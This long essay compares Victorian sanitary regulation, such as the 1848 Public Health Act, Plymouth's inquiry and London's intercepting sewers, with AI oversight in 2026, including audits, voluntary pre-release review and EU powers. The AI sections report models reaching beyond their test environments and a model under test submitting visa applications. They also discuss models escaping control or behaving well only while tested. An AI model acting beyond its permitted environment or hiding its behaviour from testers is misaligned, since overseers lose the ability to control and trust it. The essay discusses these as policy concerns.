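By June 1852 the Act applied to 137 places, 71 through provisional orders and 66 through orders of the Privy Council. Sir George Pechell, an MP who disliked the Act, gave these figures in a parliamentary speech in March 1853, recorded in Hansard. The General Board had decided against applying the Act for the time being in 12 other places, including Birmingham, Bath and Cambridge. Brayshay and Pointon (1983), in *Local Politics and Public Health in Mid-Nineteenth-Century Plymouth*, count 284 towns that had asked for the Act and 182 that had completed the process by December 1853.

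York, Southampton, Dover and Coventry adopted it readily. But many applicants were already fairly healthy or too small to afford much building, and the first fifteen places to petition averaged fewer than 18,000 people. Birmingham, Newcastle and Hull kept the General Board out by revising their local Acts or obtaining new ones. According to Brayshay and Pointon, these Acts seldom covered everything a growing town needed and often cost ratepayers more, but they left power with the people who already held it.

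The General Board's critics accused it of forcing the Act on towns. Shaftesbury replied in the Lords in July 1854, according to Hansard, that 168 of the 182 places had come under the Act by petition. The other 14 had come under it after their councils or vestries (parish meetings) pointed to high mortality. He said the board had never used the death rate to impose the Act on its own authority.

Shaftesbury was defending his own record, but nobody in that debate disputed his figures. A petition needed only a tenth of the ratepayers, however, so the figures do not show that most people in those towns had agreed. According to Pechell, 336 of the 1,938 ratepayers in Bromyard, a small Herefordshire town, supported the Act and 1,266 protested against it. Supporters and opponents could therefore disagree about whether such a case was voluntary or compulsory.

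### Six years in Plymouth

Plymouth had about 52,000 people in 1851, and its death rate was slightly over the threshold even before the cholera of 1849. A survey led by W. J. Odgers, a Unitarian minister, had found that only 1,763 of the town's 4,930 houses were connected to any drain. The town council controlled the water supply, while a separate body of improvement commissioners controlled drains and streets. The commissioners largely chose their own successors and charged a rate of a shilling in the pound, twice the highest rate of any new local board in England.

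In 1849 cholera killed 819 people in the town. H. C. Martin, a retired army captain, collected signatures for a petition, which reached the General Board in December. Anonymous letters in the local paper called him a troublemaker, and one warned that the inquiry might leave him "completely smashed to ATOMS".

The inquiry did not open until January 1852. The inspector, Robert Rawlinson, heard Martin describe a room where seven men lay dead of cholera while a survivor broiled a piece of pork. The town's superintendent registrar argued that Irish residents and sailors had inflated the death rate. Rawlinson answered that their deaths were exactly why the town needed an inquiry. In his report, he blamed the divided control of water and drains, among other things, and called the constitution of the commissioners "vicious".

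The commissioners sent London an eighteen-page rebuttal in April 1853 and proposed two local bills of their own. About 5,400 townspeople had already signed a petition against those bills. A ratepayers' committee wrote to other towns and learned that adopting the 1848 Act cost about £100 in legal expenses, while the local bills would cost £3,000 to £4,000.

Cholera then returned. A resident complained to Lord Palmerston, the Home Secretary, that gravediggers were reusing graves and exposing half-decayed bodies. Palmerston passed the complaint to the council, which blamed the General Board for interfering with its efforts. But in February 1854 the council approved a provisional order, and Parliament confirmed it that July. Construction of the new sewers began in 1856, more than six years after the petition. The commissioners' chairman, William Mortimer, kept writing letters of protest until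 1867, though officials in London had stopped acknowledging them by then.

### Why ratepayers and defenders of local government resisted

Many opponents objected to paying for works they had not asked for. In August 1854, according to Hansard, Lord Seymour complained that people had an inquiry forced on them and then had to pay for a survey. Others objected to losing control of local affairs. Joshua Toulmin Smith, a London lawyer and the best-known defender of local self-government, argued that English liberty depended on parishes and towns running their own affairs, and that appointed commissioners threatened that liberty.

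Pechell thought it was easy to get a tenth of a town to sign when someone promised them wide streets, plenty of water and comfortable water closets. He also said that inspectors always recommended the Act because otherwise they would have no work. He was wrong about "always", since he himself listed 12 places where the board had declined to apply it. But his list does not prove that inspectors were impartial, because it included Birmingham, where ratepayers had already defeated the Act twice in Parliament.

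Some inspections were careless. At Bromyard the inspector cited three funerals in one day as evidence of the town's condition, although the dead were women aged 72, 92 and 95.

The law could be hard to follow. Pechell described the provisional order for a town of 60,000 people, which left out 35 of the 142 clauses of the Public Health Act, borrowed 100 clauses from two other Acts and struck 85 out of the town's local Act. Even Lord Seymour, a former president of the General Board, said that the form of such orders made it almost impossible to know what they contained.

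Sir William Molesworth, the president in 1853, replied mainly that provisional orders saved money. A local improvement Act cost about £2,400 on average, and a provisional order about £102. He estimated that 151 places had together saved £350,000. The saving was real, but his reply did not address towns that wanted neither.

### The vote that removed Chadwick

The General Board's five-year term ended in August 1853, and a one-session extension ran out the following summer. On 31 July 1854 Palmerston asked the Commons to continue the Board for two more years. Seymour moved to reject the bill and won by 74 votes to 65, as Dickens Journals Online records. The weekly *Leader*, reproduced by the Nineteenth-Century Serials Edition, blamed much of this on personal spite and noted that Chadwick's many enemies loudly cheered Seymour's speech.

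Seymour had been president because the post came with the ministry of works. Two weeks before the vote, Shaftesbury told the Lords that Seymour had attended seven of the board's meetings and missed more than 400. Seymour said the other members always thwarted him. Whoever was right, the arrangement was seriously flawed, because the minister who should have defended the board in the Commons had hardly taken part in its work, and Chadwick, who did most of that work, was not in Parliament and could not reply.

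Chadwick left with a pension and never held public office again. Parliament then reorganized the General Board under a president with a seat in the Commons and renewed the board one year at a time. Benjamin Hall was the first president.

### From permission to duty, 1858 to 1875

Two Acts of 1858 ended the General Board and divided its work. The Local Government Act let a town council adopt the sanitary powers without a petition or an inspector. *Sanitary Legislation*, a notice in a medical journal that October, reports that adoption required a month's warning of the meeting and the votes of two thirds of the members present. A small office in the Home Office handled what remained of central supervision. The Public Health Act moved the powers over epidemic disease to the Privy Council, at first for only a year. John Simon became the Privy Council's medical officer and sent doctors to investigate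 towns with high death rates, but he could not make a town act on what they found.

Hundreds of places adopted the new Act over the following decade. Many villages did so to escape an 1862 highways law that would have merged their road management with their neighbours', so the number of adoptions is a poor measure of how many drains were built.

The UK Parliament's *Sanitary Act 1866*, passed in August, began to make sanitary work compulsory. Simon later joked that sanitary law had at last acquired an imperative mood. Section 10 let a local authority order an owner to drain a house. If the owner did nothing, the authority could build the drain and recover the cost. Section 49 applied the same method to the authorities. When someone complained that a town had failed to provide sewers or a safe water supply, the Home Secretary could hold an inquiry and set a deadline. If the town missed it,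 he could appoint someone to do the work and charge the town.

This default power still depended on a complaint, and responsibility for health remained split among several bodies in each place. A royal commission recommended bringing them together. In 1871 Parliament created the Local Government Board, which combined the supervision of poor relief with the sanitary work of the Home Office and the Privy Council. Officials from the poor-relief side dominated the board and ignored Simon's advice, and he resigned in 1876.

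UK Parliament's *Public Health Act 1872* made participation compulsory by dividing all of England and Wales outside London into urban and rural sanitary authorities. Section 7 gave each urban authority the powers and obligations that local boards, sewer authorities and others had held separately, so Plymouth's old division of responsibility for water and drains could not have continued.

The Act of 1875 then gathered sanitary law into one code. Every authority had to keep its sewers in repair and build whatever sewers its district needed. If the Local Government Board received a complaint and an inquiry confirmed it, the board had to issue an order with a time limit. If the authority missed the deadline, the board could get a writ of mandamus, a court order commanding a public body to do its duty, or appoint someone to do the work at the authority's expense. That person had all the authority's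 powers except levying rates.

The duty to supply water was weaker because it applied only where the existing supply endangered health and the authority could get a proper one at a reasonable cost. A reluctant council could dispute whether these conditions were met. The Local Government Board also preferred persuasion to taking over a town's works, and rarely completed the procedure.

### Medical officers and the threat of dismissal

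Central inspectors did not stay in a town, so someone local had to monitor its health from year to year. Liverpool appointed the first medical officer of health, William Duncan, in 1847 under a local Act, and the City of London appointed Simon in 1848. A medical officer studied the death returns, traced outbreaks, inspected houses and advised the council. The 1848 Act let each local board decide whether to appoint one. *The Rise of State Preventive Medicine* contrasts this post with that of the inspector of nuisances, a lower-ranking official who dealt with filth and whom every local board had to appoint. Parliament made medical officers compulsory in London in 1855 and in the rest of England and Wales in 1872.

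A medical officer inspected the people who employed him. Councillors often owned the houses he might condemn. Many officers worked part-time and relied on private patients, who could go elsewhere if a report cost them money. Simon had to criticise the City of London's drains while relying on its representatives to re-elect him every year.

Requiring the General Board's consent to dismissals gave local officers some protection. In Worcester the local board dismissed its surveyor, the officer in charge of its works, and the General Board refused to confirm the dismissal. Pechell told the Commons that the city's sanitary business had stopped, partly because the General Board had also blocked its by-laws. The case shows a drawback of this safeguard, which can keep bad officials in post as well as brave ones.

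After 1872 the Local Government Board offered to pay half a medical officer's salary if it approved the appointment. A council that took the money could not dismiss him without the board's consent. But the council could turn down the grant, or appoint him for a year at a time and not renew the appointment. Most medical officers outside London had no secure protection until an Act of 1921.

### Two American boards

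New York skipped the stage of voluntary adoption. In 1866 the state legislature created a Metropolitan Board of Health for New York City, Brooklyn and the surrounding area. Its members included doctors chosen by the governor, the health officer of the port and the commissioners of police. The board could declare a filthy yard or a leaking privy a nuisance, order the owner to deal with it and send in the police if he refused. It did not need a petition, and the city council could not veto its orders, which local politicians resented. In 1870 a new city charter, the work of William Tweed's political machine, replaced the board with a city health department. The duty remained, because the department kept much of the board's power.

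The National Board of Health started with weaker powers. Congress created it in March 1879, after yellow fever had killed many thousands of people in the Mississippi valley. It advised states, paid for research and collected reports of disease. That June a second Act gave it limited quarantine powers for four years, mainly where state and local rules fell short. Louisiana's board of health resisted it as federal interference, and the Marine Hospital Service, another federal agency, wanted to do the same work. Congress let the quarantine powers lapse in 1883 and formally abolished the board ten years later.

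The powers of both Chadwick's board and the National Board expired. Their opponents only had to stop a legislature from renewing those powers, rather than persuade it to repeal them, at a time when the last epidemic had faded or the board had made enemies.

### Who can inspect an AI model, and who can compel a developer

The UK AI Security Institute, which the British government founded in 2023, tests frontier models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. Developers give it access by agreement, sometimes before release. Its US counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the Commerce Department and also works through agreements. Neither can order a company to hand over a model or delay its release. A June 2026 order by President Trump set up a review period before release, but Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*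 (2026) reports that the review is voluntary and gives the government no power to block a launch.

The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, has had much stronger powers over developers of general-purpose models since August 2026. It can demand documents from them. If those are not enough, it can evaluate a model itself or through outside experts, with access to the source code where necessary. It can also require a developer to reduce a serious risk, restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market. Fines can reach 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

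The EU also has something like the complaint that started an inquiry in 1866. A panel of independent scientists can send the AI Office a formal alert about a model, and companies that build products on a model can complain about its developer. The office can also open a case without an alert or a complaint.

In early October 2026, the White House set up the Super Intelligence Force, an AI task force that is still working out its role. The director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission head it, according to *Trump unveils AI task force* (Ruberry, 2026). It had formally adopted its charter by mid-October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026). It has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities and to determine the federal government's responsibility, according to a Wall Street Journal article quoted in *New AI Czar Unveils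 Goals* (Political Wire, 2026).

An incident at Anthropic prompted the task force's first action. A State Department spokesman said that a model under test had submitted visa applications (Gold, 2026, *Trump AI directive sparks questions*). The task force told AI companies to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*).

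### The White House accord

The main federal commitments come from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September 2026. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes four layers of control:

- Internal controls monitor a model's abilities and alignment during training and use, including the risk that it will help with cyber, biological or chemical attacks. They should also stop it from getting into computer systems in ways nobody intended.
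- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the faults it finds.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board of directors receives reports from all of them and makes sure that repairs happen.

The accord followed several cases in which models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached beyond their test environments. It creates no new legal requirements. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves, although the text leaves open the possibility that governments may eventually turn the measures into law.

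The accord had no dates at first. In December the companies agreed to a timetable with the task force, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, sets out:

| What each company is to do | By |
|---|---|
| Set up its own team to watch over the safety of its models | 31 December 2026 |
| Engage an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Publish a plan, with dates, for technical safety controls | 31 December 2026 |
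| Adopt basic internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Try to convene an independent board committee to check compliance | 31 January 2027 |

These pledges remain voluntary, and they set no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. The Federal Trade Commission may be able to enforce them indirectly, because it can act against companies that deceive the public. A company that advertised an independent audit and never had one might face a case, but that would only punish the false statement and would not require any company to have an audit.

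The accord includes the companies with the strongest public models, whereas several of the largest towns stayed out of the 1848 Act. But Microsoft and Amazon did not sign the accord, and neither did any Chinese developer. A signatory can leave the accord without breaking a law, which a town under the Act could not do once Parliament had confirmed its order.

### Access, publication, default and independence

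This table compares two Victorian boards with the main bodies that can examine AI models:

| Body | Access | Publication | Power if the other side does nothing | Independence from those it inspects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General Board of Health, 1848 | Public inquiry, after a petition or a high death rate | Published its inspectors' reports | Very little | Independent of towns, though critics said its inspectors gained work from each adoption |
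| Local Government Board, 1875 | Inquiry after a complaint | Published many reports | Could have the work done and charge the town | Independent of towns, but relied on medical officers whom towns employed |
| UK AI Security Institute | By agreement with developers | Publishes selected results | None | Government pays, but access depends on developers' goodwill |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation | By agreement with developers | Publishes selected results | None | Government pays, but access depends on developers' goodwill |
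| EU AI Office | Can demand documents and access to models | No general duty to publish evaluations | Can restrict or withdraw a model and impose fines | Independent of developers, but part of the Commission |
| Auditors under the White House accord | Whatever the developer allows | Report to the board committee | None | The developer chooses and pays them |

None of the AI bodies makes its inspections as public as the General Board did. Captain Martin could tell an inspector what he had seen, with the commissioners he blamed present, and Plymouth's newspapers printed his account. Some secrecy about AI is justified, because a full account of how a model helped with a cyberattack could teach someone else to do it. But that risk does not justify withholding the scope of a test, who carried it out, or whether the developer fixed the problem.

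The default power carries over to AI only in part. When a town refused to build a sewer, an appointed engineer could build one, because engineers knew how. No official can take over a frontier model and make it reliably safe, because even its developers don't know how. The EU can stop a company from selling a model in Europe, but that is closer to closing a polluted well than to laying a new water main. A regulator could still arrange neglected work, such as an evaluation or a security test, and bill the developer.

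The accord is weakest on independence. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, points out that it does not define who may act as an auditor, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. A company could hire the firm that helped design its controls, limit what that firm examined and publish a favourable result. Desai wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of commercial ties, published methods and outside review of the auditors' work. She runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI audits, and strict qualifications would favour firms like hers. Her criticism of these omissions is still sound, and anyone can check it against the accord's two pages.

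Medical officers could lose their jobs for an honest report, and an AI auditor who depends on one large client is in a similar position. Disclosure would not solve this problem. The Victorian remedy was to require an outside body's consent before a council could dismiss its officer. The way councils evaded this rule suggests that a modern version would have to cover expiring contracts as well as dismissals. Under the accord, the main safeguard is the board committee, which hears from the auditor directly and could object if managers tried to replace the auditor after an unfavorable report.

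## How epidemics and the Great Stink got shelved plans built

Parliament created the General Board of Health while cholera was spreading across Europe towards Britain, and passed the Sanitary Act of 1866 in the worst weeks of an epidemic in London. Crises like these helped produce safety laws, but the laws that lasted mostly came from plans drawn up earlier, and several powers that Parliament granted in a hurry ended when the epidemics did.

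### Four epidemics and their laws

| Epidemic | Laws passed around that time | What happened afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1831 to 1832 | A temporary Act let local boards pay for cholera measures out of the poor rate | The Act expired and the government disbanded its central board |
| 1848 to 1849 | The Public Health Act passed weeks before the first British cases. Another Act let ministers switch on emergency powers for up to six months at a time | The emergency powers lapsed, but ministers could revive them. Chadwick lost his post in 1854 |
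| 1853 to 1854 | Acts of 1855 strengthened the law on nuisances and created a Metropolitan Board of Works for London | The London board kept its powers. The General Board of Health ended in 1858 |
| 1866 | The Sanitary Act let central government do a town's neglected work and charge the town | The power survived and passed into the Act of 1875 |

The contents of the 1848 Act came from Chadwick's report and the Health of Towns Commission, which were three to six years old by then. Governments had introduced health bills in 1845 and 1847 but failed to pass them. The approach of cholera helped the third attempt succeed.

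The Commons voted against keeping the central board in July 1854, even though cholera deaths in London were rising. The Acts of 1872 and 1875 followed a royal commission rather than an epidemic.

The powers granted in 1832 lapsed because cholera was the only reason for them. Chadwick justified drains by the ordinary death rate, which was high every year, so the case for drains remained after cholera subsided.

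### London's plan and the veto that stalled it

London's drainage is the clearest example of how much preparation a crisis needs. In the early nineteenth century, about 300 local bodies with 10,000 commissioners between them looked after paving, lighting and drains in the built-up area outside the old City, according to The History of London's *The Metropolitan Board of Works*. The parish of St Pancras alone had at least 16 paving boards.

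The Metropolitan Commission of Sewers, which took over most of the drains in 1848, never built a main drainage system. Its members quarrelled, and the government kept replacing them. But it got the Ordnance Survey, the national mapping agency, to map London and measure the height of its streets, which engineers needed to know to make sewage run downhill. It also invited designs from the public. Bazalgette, who joined its staff in 1849 and became its engineer a few years later, reviewed 137 proposals, according to the Museum of London's *How Bazalgette built London's first super sewer*.

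Many of the plans proposed laying new sewers across the path of London's main sewers, which ran downhill into the Thames, to catch the sewage before it reached the river. The painter John Martin had campaigned for something similar in the 1830s, and Bazalgette's predecessor, Frank Forster, had worked out a version before he died in 1852. Bazalgette turned the idea into a detailed design with levels, sizes and costs.

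The Metropolitan Board of Works replaced the commission in January 1856 and made Bazalgette its chief engineer. The Act that created the Board required it to keep sewage out of the Thames in and near London, but forbade it to start building until the government's Commissioners of Works had approved the plan.

Benjamin Hall, the minister in charge of that department, had earlier run the General Board of Health. When Bazalgette's plan reached him in the summer of 1856, he objected that the sewers would empty too close to London and that the tide might carry the sewage back. The Metropolitan Board of Works moved the outfalls further down the river. Hall was still not satisfied and sent the matter to three outside engineers, who in 1857 recommended outfalls much nearer the sea. The Board of Works thought their scheme far too expensive and asked other engineers to review it, and these reviewers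 sided with Bazalgette.

By 10 May 1858 the argument had lasted nearly two years. According to Hansard, Charles Butler, a London MP, told the Commons that cost estimates ranged from £1.2 million to £5.4 million. Some people doubted that any of the schemes would clean the river.

### The summer of 1858

June was very hot. The Thames was low, and the sewage in it rotted under the windows of the new Houses of Parliament. Staff hung curtains soaked in chloride of lime over the windows, but members still fled from rooms on the river side with handkerchiefs over their noses. *The Times* said that "the force of sheer stench" had all but compelled Parliament to legislate, as Daunton (2025) notes in *Why Does Britain Have a Water and Sewage Crisis?*

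Benjamin Disraeli, the Chancellor of the Exchequer, introduced a bill on 15 July. It passed its third reading in the Commons nine days later and became law on 2 August. The Act made three changes:

- It removed the government's veto and left the choice of plan to the Board.
- It imposed a special sewage rate of 3d in the pound, or 1.25 per cent of a property's rateable value, on London for 40 years.
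- It let the Board borrow £3 million with a government guarantee, which brought the interest down to 4 per cent.

The guarantee was necessary because, as Disraeli admitted, lenders would not have advanced such sums cheaply against an ordinary yearly rate. He refused to spend national taxes on the sewers because he considered them London's responsibility.

Members still had doubts about the plan and the Board. Hansard reports that on 22 July one of them complained that the bill's wording pointed towards a particular scheme with an outfall at Barking Creek, and that he wanted to give the Board powers without tying it to any plan. Two days later another said that most of the Board's members had no particular qualification for the job. These were reasonable worries about a body about to spend £3 million, but they no longer caused any delay.

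Miasma theory made the smell urgent, because a member of Parliament who believed that foul air caused cholera had reason to think he was breathing in a deadly disease at work. But London had no cholera epidemic that summer. William Budd later pointed out that fever and diarrhoea had been less common than usual, although the sewage of more than two million people had been rotting in the heat. The stink was therefore good evidence against miasma theory, even though the theory had led Parliament to act.

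### How the intercepting sewers worked

Bazalgette's system had five main tunnels running west to east, three north of the Thames and two south of it. An article from Charles Dickens's magazine, reproduced by Dickens Journals Online, describes them as "sewer-girdles round London" and names Bazalgette's chief assistants. The tunnels were meant to keep filth out of the Thames, and one of the assistants, Lovick, had reported on flushing it into the river in 1849.

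The sewage travelled in four stages:

1. It left the houses through the existing street sewers and ran downhill towards the Thames.
2. A new tunnel crossed the old sewer's path and caught the sewage before it reached the river.
3. The tunnel sloped gently eastwards, so the sewage flowed without pumping for most of the way. Steam engines lifted it where the ground was too low, by about 36 feet at Abbey Mills in east London.
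4. Reservoirs at Barking Creek on the north bank and Crossness on the south held the sewage until high tide. Workers then released it, and the falling tide carried it towards the sea.

Bazalgette used the timing in the fourth step to answer people who wanted the outfalls nearer the sea. He calculated that releasing sewage at high water had the same effect as releasing it at low water twelve miles further downriver. When heavy rain filled the tunnels, the extra water and some sewage still overflowed into the Thames.

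Work began in January 1859. The Prince of Wales opened Crossness in April 1865, and Abbey Mills followed in July 1868, according to Halliday (2019). He lists 82 miles of intercepting sewers, 165 miles of rebuilt main sewers and 1,100 miles of new street sewers. Daunton puts the cost at £4.1 million. One of the northern tunnels had to wait for a new embankment along the Thames, and the last pumping station, at Pimlico, opened in 1875. The low-level sewer was unfinished when cholera struck east London in 1866.

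### What was ready, and what the stink left out

London's single sanitation authority was already two and a half years old when the Great Stink came. The Rapid Transition Alliance, which collects examples of fast social change, mistakenly counts its creation as part of a quick and united response by politicians. The authority already had a street survey, a costed design and an engineer with experienced staff, and it could levy rates and borrow. It still needed permission and cheap credit, and Parliament could supply both with one short Act. If the hot summer had come in 1848, Parliament would have had no design to approve.

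The Act also did less than its admirers suggest, because it overrode Hall's objection without resolving it. The reservoirs did not treat the sewage, and people living downstream complained about the river for years. In 1878 the pleasure steamer *Princess Alice* sank after a collision near the outfalls, soon after sewage had been released, and more than 600 people died. The collision caused the disaster, but the filthy water added to the outcry. From 1887 ships carried the solid sewage out to sea.

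Parliament did not do for other towns what it had done for London. In the year of the Great Stink, Charles Adderley, a landowner and politician, took Birmingham to court for polluting the river Tame. He wanted only to make the city clean its sewage by the best available means, not to stop it from using its sewers. According to Daunton, the judge granted him an order against new outfalls, but the city did little and the case dragged on until 1895. An 1876 national law against river pollution set no standard for water quality and left most of the enforcement to the town authorities that caused the pollution.

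### From Claude Mythos Preview to the order of 2 June

In 2026 an alarm over AI and hacking produced a government order in eight weeks. On 7 April Anthropic announced that it would not make its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, generally available. The company feared that a broad release would help attackers, as Constellation Research reported in *Anthropic launches Project Glasswing, Claude Mythos Preview in AI cybersecurity push* (2026). The model had found thousands of zero-day vulnerabilities, flaws unknown to the software's makers. According to its *Project Glasswing*, Anthropic gave access to eleven launch partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations, so they could repair important software first.

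The Treasury secretary and the Federal Reserve chair soon called an urgent meeting with the heads of Wall Street banks. Kahn reported in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (2026) that the White House stopped Anthropic from offering the model to more companies but did not apply the same scrutiny to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which was almost as capable. Officials made these decisions case by case, with no published rule.

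By 20 May the White House had a seven-page draft order. It would have let developers give the government access to their most capable models for up to 90 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. PPC Land's *Trump's AI cybersecurity order* (2026) quotes the clause that ruled out compulsory licences. President Trump was due to sign the order on 21 May, but the White House called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some of the invited executives were already on their way.

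David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had phoned him that morning. Kahn reports that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, who run companies that build AI models, made similar calls. Sacks feared that the voluntary review would work like a licence and slow releases, and that a later government could easily make it compulsory. Others thought 90 days was too long in a race with China. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) supported the draft, but in *AI Governance by Phone Call* they accepted that it was unclear whether the government had enough staff for the reviews, since developers had recently released six models in three months. Anthropic and OpenAI had backed the voluntary review.

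Trump signed a revised order on 2 June without a ceremony. The main change was a shorter review period, cut from 90 days to 30. Some in the industry had wanted 14, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), by the lobbying firm BGR. One of the firm's directors thought Sacks had delayed the order without winning the argument over its contents, because the signed version was practically the same.

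### What the order requires

The text of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) gives federal agencies duties with deadlines but leaves developers free to take part or not:

| Who | What | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Security agencies | Strengthen the defences of government computer systems, starting within 30 days | Required |
| The Treasury and security agencies | Set up a clearing house within 30 days to find software flaws and distribute repairs | Required, but companies join by choice |
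| The National Security Agency (NSA) and other agencies | Create a secret test of models' hacking ability within 60 days. The NSA's director then decides which are "covered frontier models" | Required |
| Developers | Ask whether a model is covered, give the government up to 30 days' access, and help to choose the trusted partners who get it next | Voluntary |

A developer cannot opt out of the label, because the NSA may assess a model whether or not its developer agrees, and it need not share the result (Breaking Defense, 2026). The order attaches no duty to the label, but a company might find it hard to ignore. An analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute warned that officials could use the label against companies they were in dispute with, such as Anthropic (O'Brien, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*, 2026).

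By 26 June the government had temporarily withdrawn public access to Anthropic's Fable model over security fears, and OpenAI appeared to be limiting GPT-5.6 to a few American companies at the government's request. These interventions seemed to bear out Sacks's fear, and the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) concluded that the voluntary scheme had become a licensing system in practice. But the lack of a clear rule seems a better explanation for them than the existence of a voluntary one, because the White House had been restricting Mythos before it had any order.

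### Which AI plans were ready

The order built on testing agreements and a proposal that existed before the alarm. On 5 May the Center for AI Standards and Innovation had announced agreements with several leading developers to test models before release, according to EY's *Trump administration executive action alert* (2026). Frazier and the former White House adviser Dean Ball had already proposed giving the government a short period to examine a model before its release.

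The order had no equivalent of London's street survey to draw on, because there was no agreed measure of when a model becomes dangerous. It told agencies to create one in 60 days. Officials had also argued over who should do the testing. The Commerce Department had the agreements with developers, but Kahn notes that its experts did not necessarily have access to secret intelligence or the skills of the security agencies. Earlier plans were no longer available because Trump had repealed many of President Biden's AI rules within hours of returning to office. Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed the new order but complained that the administration was redoing something it had "hastily dismantled".

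The order left out most dangers that do not involve hacking, including biological weapons and models that escape their developers' control. The framework that followed in August covers only closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) found that it does not clearly define either "state-of-the-art" or a national security risk. The government had still not published the framework by 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026). The accord of September 2026 addressed models that get into other computer systems.

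In the week Trump signed the order, a Republican and a Democrat in the House released a more complete plan, a draft bill of more than 250 pages. It would require frontier developers to undergo outside audits, report incidents and protect whistleblowers, and it would override state laws on how companies develop models. EY thought it unlikely to pass in 2026. Like Bazalgette's design in 1857, it could be ready if an alarm gives legislators a reason to act.

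### The case against waiting for a crisis

Politicians respond to harms they can see or smell. Parliament acted when the Thames stank, but infected water could look clean, as it did at Broad Street. In *On the Main Drainage of London* (1865), Bazalgette remarked that most city dwellers are unaware of how much underground work their health depends on. An AI model's hacking ability is unusually easy to demonstrate, because an expert can check that a flaw it finds is real. A model that behaves well only while people are testing it would give no such warning.

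A frightened government can also write bad law. Frazier and Rozenshtein argue that the choice is between careful rules now and indiscriminate ones after an attack, when a White House under pressure will use whatever it can put together quickly. Hashim, in *Government control of AI has begun*, agrees that it takes a crisis to get Congress to act, but warns that the White House cannot keep improvising its decisions on access.

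The most serious objection is that an AI failure might be too large to learn from. Cholera killed about three in every thousand people in England and Wales in 1849. Parliament, the engineers and the General Register Office all survived, and the disease returned often enough for Snow to compare one epidemic with the next. If an AI system took control from people, as some researchers fear, there would be no second failure to study. People who think this very unlikely can give the objection less weight, but it applies even if the risk is low, because the damage would be permanent.

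The alarms of 1858 and April 2026 both did much less harm than an epidemic. The stink made members of Parliament miserable without causing a wave of deaths, and Anthropic disclosed what Mythos could do before attackers had it. Such warnings are valuable, but nobody can count on getting one in time. Winter and Bullock's *Radical Optionality* points out that institutions often miss fast growth until it is too late, citing the International Energy Agency, which underestimated solar power for more than a decade while the industry grew by about 25 per cent a year. Even with a finished design, London took ten years after the Great Stink to get the pumps at Abbey Mills running, far longer than any frontier model stays current.

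## Engineering standards for drains, water and AI models

Bazalgette could specify levels and sizes in his drawings because engineers knew far more about how water moves than doctors knew about cholera. Engineers still disagreed, and their most bitter dispute around 1850 was over whether to drain an ordinary street with a brick tunnel or a pottery pipe.

### Small pipes or brick tunnels

Older town sewers were brick tunnels, often with flat floors, and many were large enough for a man to crawl along with a shovel. Chadwick wanted smooth, round pipes of glazed stoneware, which Henry Doulton's pottery in Lambeth began to produce in quantity in 1846. A 4-inch pipe would drain a house, and somewhat larger ones would drain most streets. They cost much less than tunnels, and sewage could not soak through the glaze as it did through brick. Chadwick's main argument was that large sewers filled with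 filth because of their size. A trickle spread across a wide floor is shallow and flows slowly, so the solids in it settle.

In a trial near the Edgware Road, London's sewer surveyors laid 560 feet of 12-inch pipe along the floor of a brick sewer five and a half feet high and sent all the sewage through the pipe. The sewage ran about four and a half times as fast as it had over the brick and left no deposit. In heavy rain, people could hear stones rattling through the pipe.

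Bazalgette and many other engineers had practical objections. The early pipes were brittle and poorly jointed. A rag or a piece of wood could block one, and nobody could climb in to clear it. When the Metropolitan Commission of Sewers dug up some of its pipe sewers in the early 1850s, Bazalgette reported that many had cracked or silted up. Chadwick's allies replied that the failure of badly made and badly laid pipes was no evidence against good ones.

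Events in Croydon, a market town south of London, seemed to settle the matter against Chadwick. The town was among the first to adopt the 1848 Act, and by the end of 1851 it had a new waterworks and was laying pipe sewers. In the autumn of 1852 a fever broke out there, almost certainly typhoid, which lasted into 1853 and killed dozens of people. Palmerston sent a doctor, Neil Arnott, and an engineer, Thomas Page, to investigate. The pipes had blocked and broken repeatedly, and Page blamed their small size. The General Board's supporters blamed careless work by the local board and its contractors.

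The argument at Croydon was mostly about foul air from choked drains. A broken sewer can also leak into a well, which is a likelier route for typhoid, but few people in 1853 were looking for that. Engineers could still fix the fault in the sewers without knowing what caused the fever. Makers produced stronger pipes with better joints, and engineers kept brick for the largest sewers. In 1859 Robert Rawlinson, the inspector who had held the Plymouth inquiry, drew up official suggestions for sewer plans. He recommended straight lines and even slopes, with an access point wherever the direction or slope changed. One person could then hold a lamp at one opening while another looked for it from the next, and a blockage or a sagging pipe would hide the light.

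### The speed that keeps a sewer clean

A sewer cleans itself if the water regularly moves fast enough to drag grit and solids along. Engineers settled from experience on a minimum of about 2 feet, or 0.6 metres, a second. Whether a pipe reaches that speed depends on its slope, its roughness and its size. The Irish engineer Robert Manning published a convenient formula for this in 1891, long after the quarrel over pipes:

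v = (1/n) × R^(2/3) × S^(1/2)

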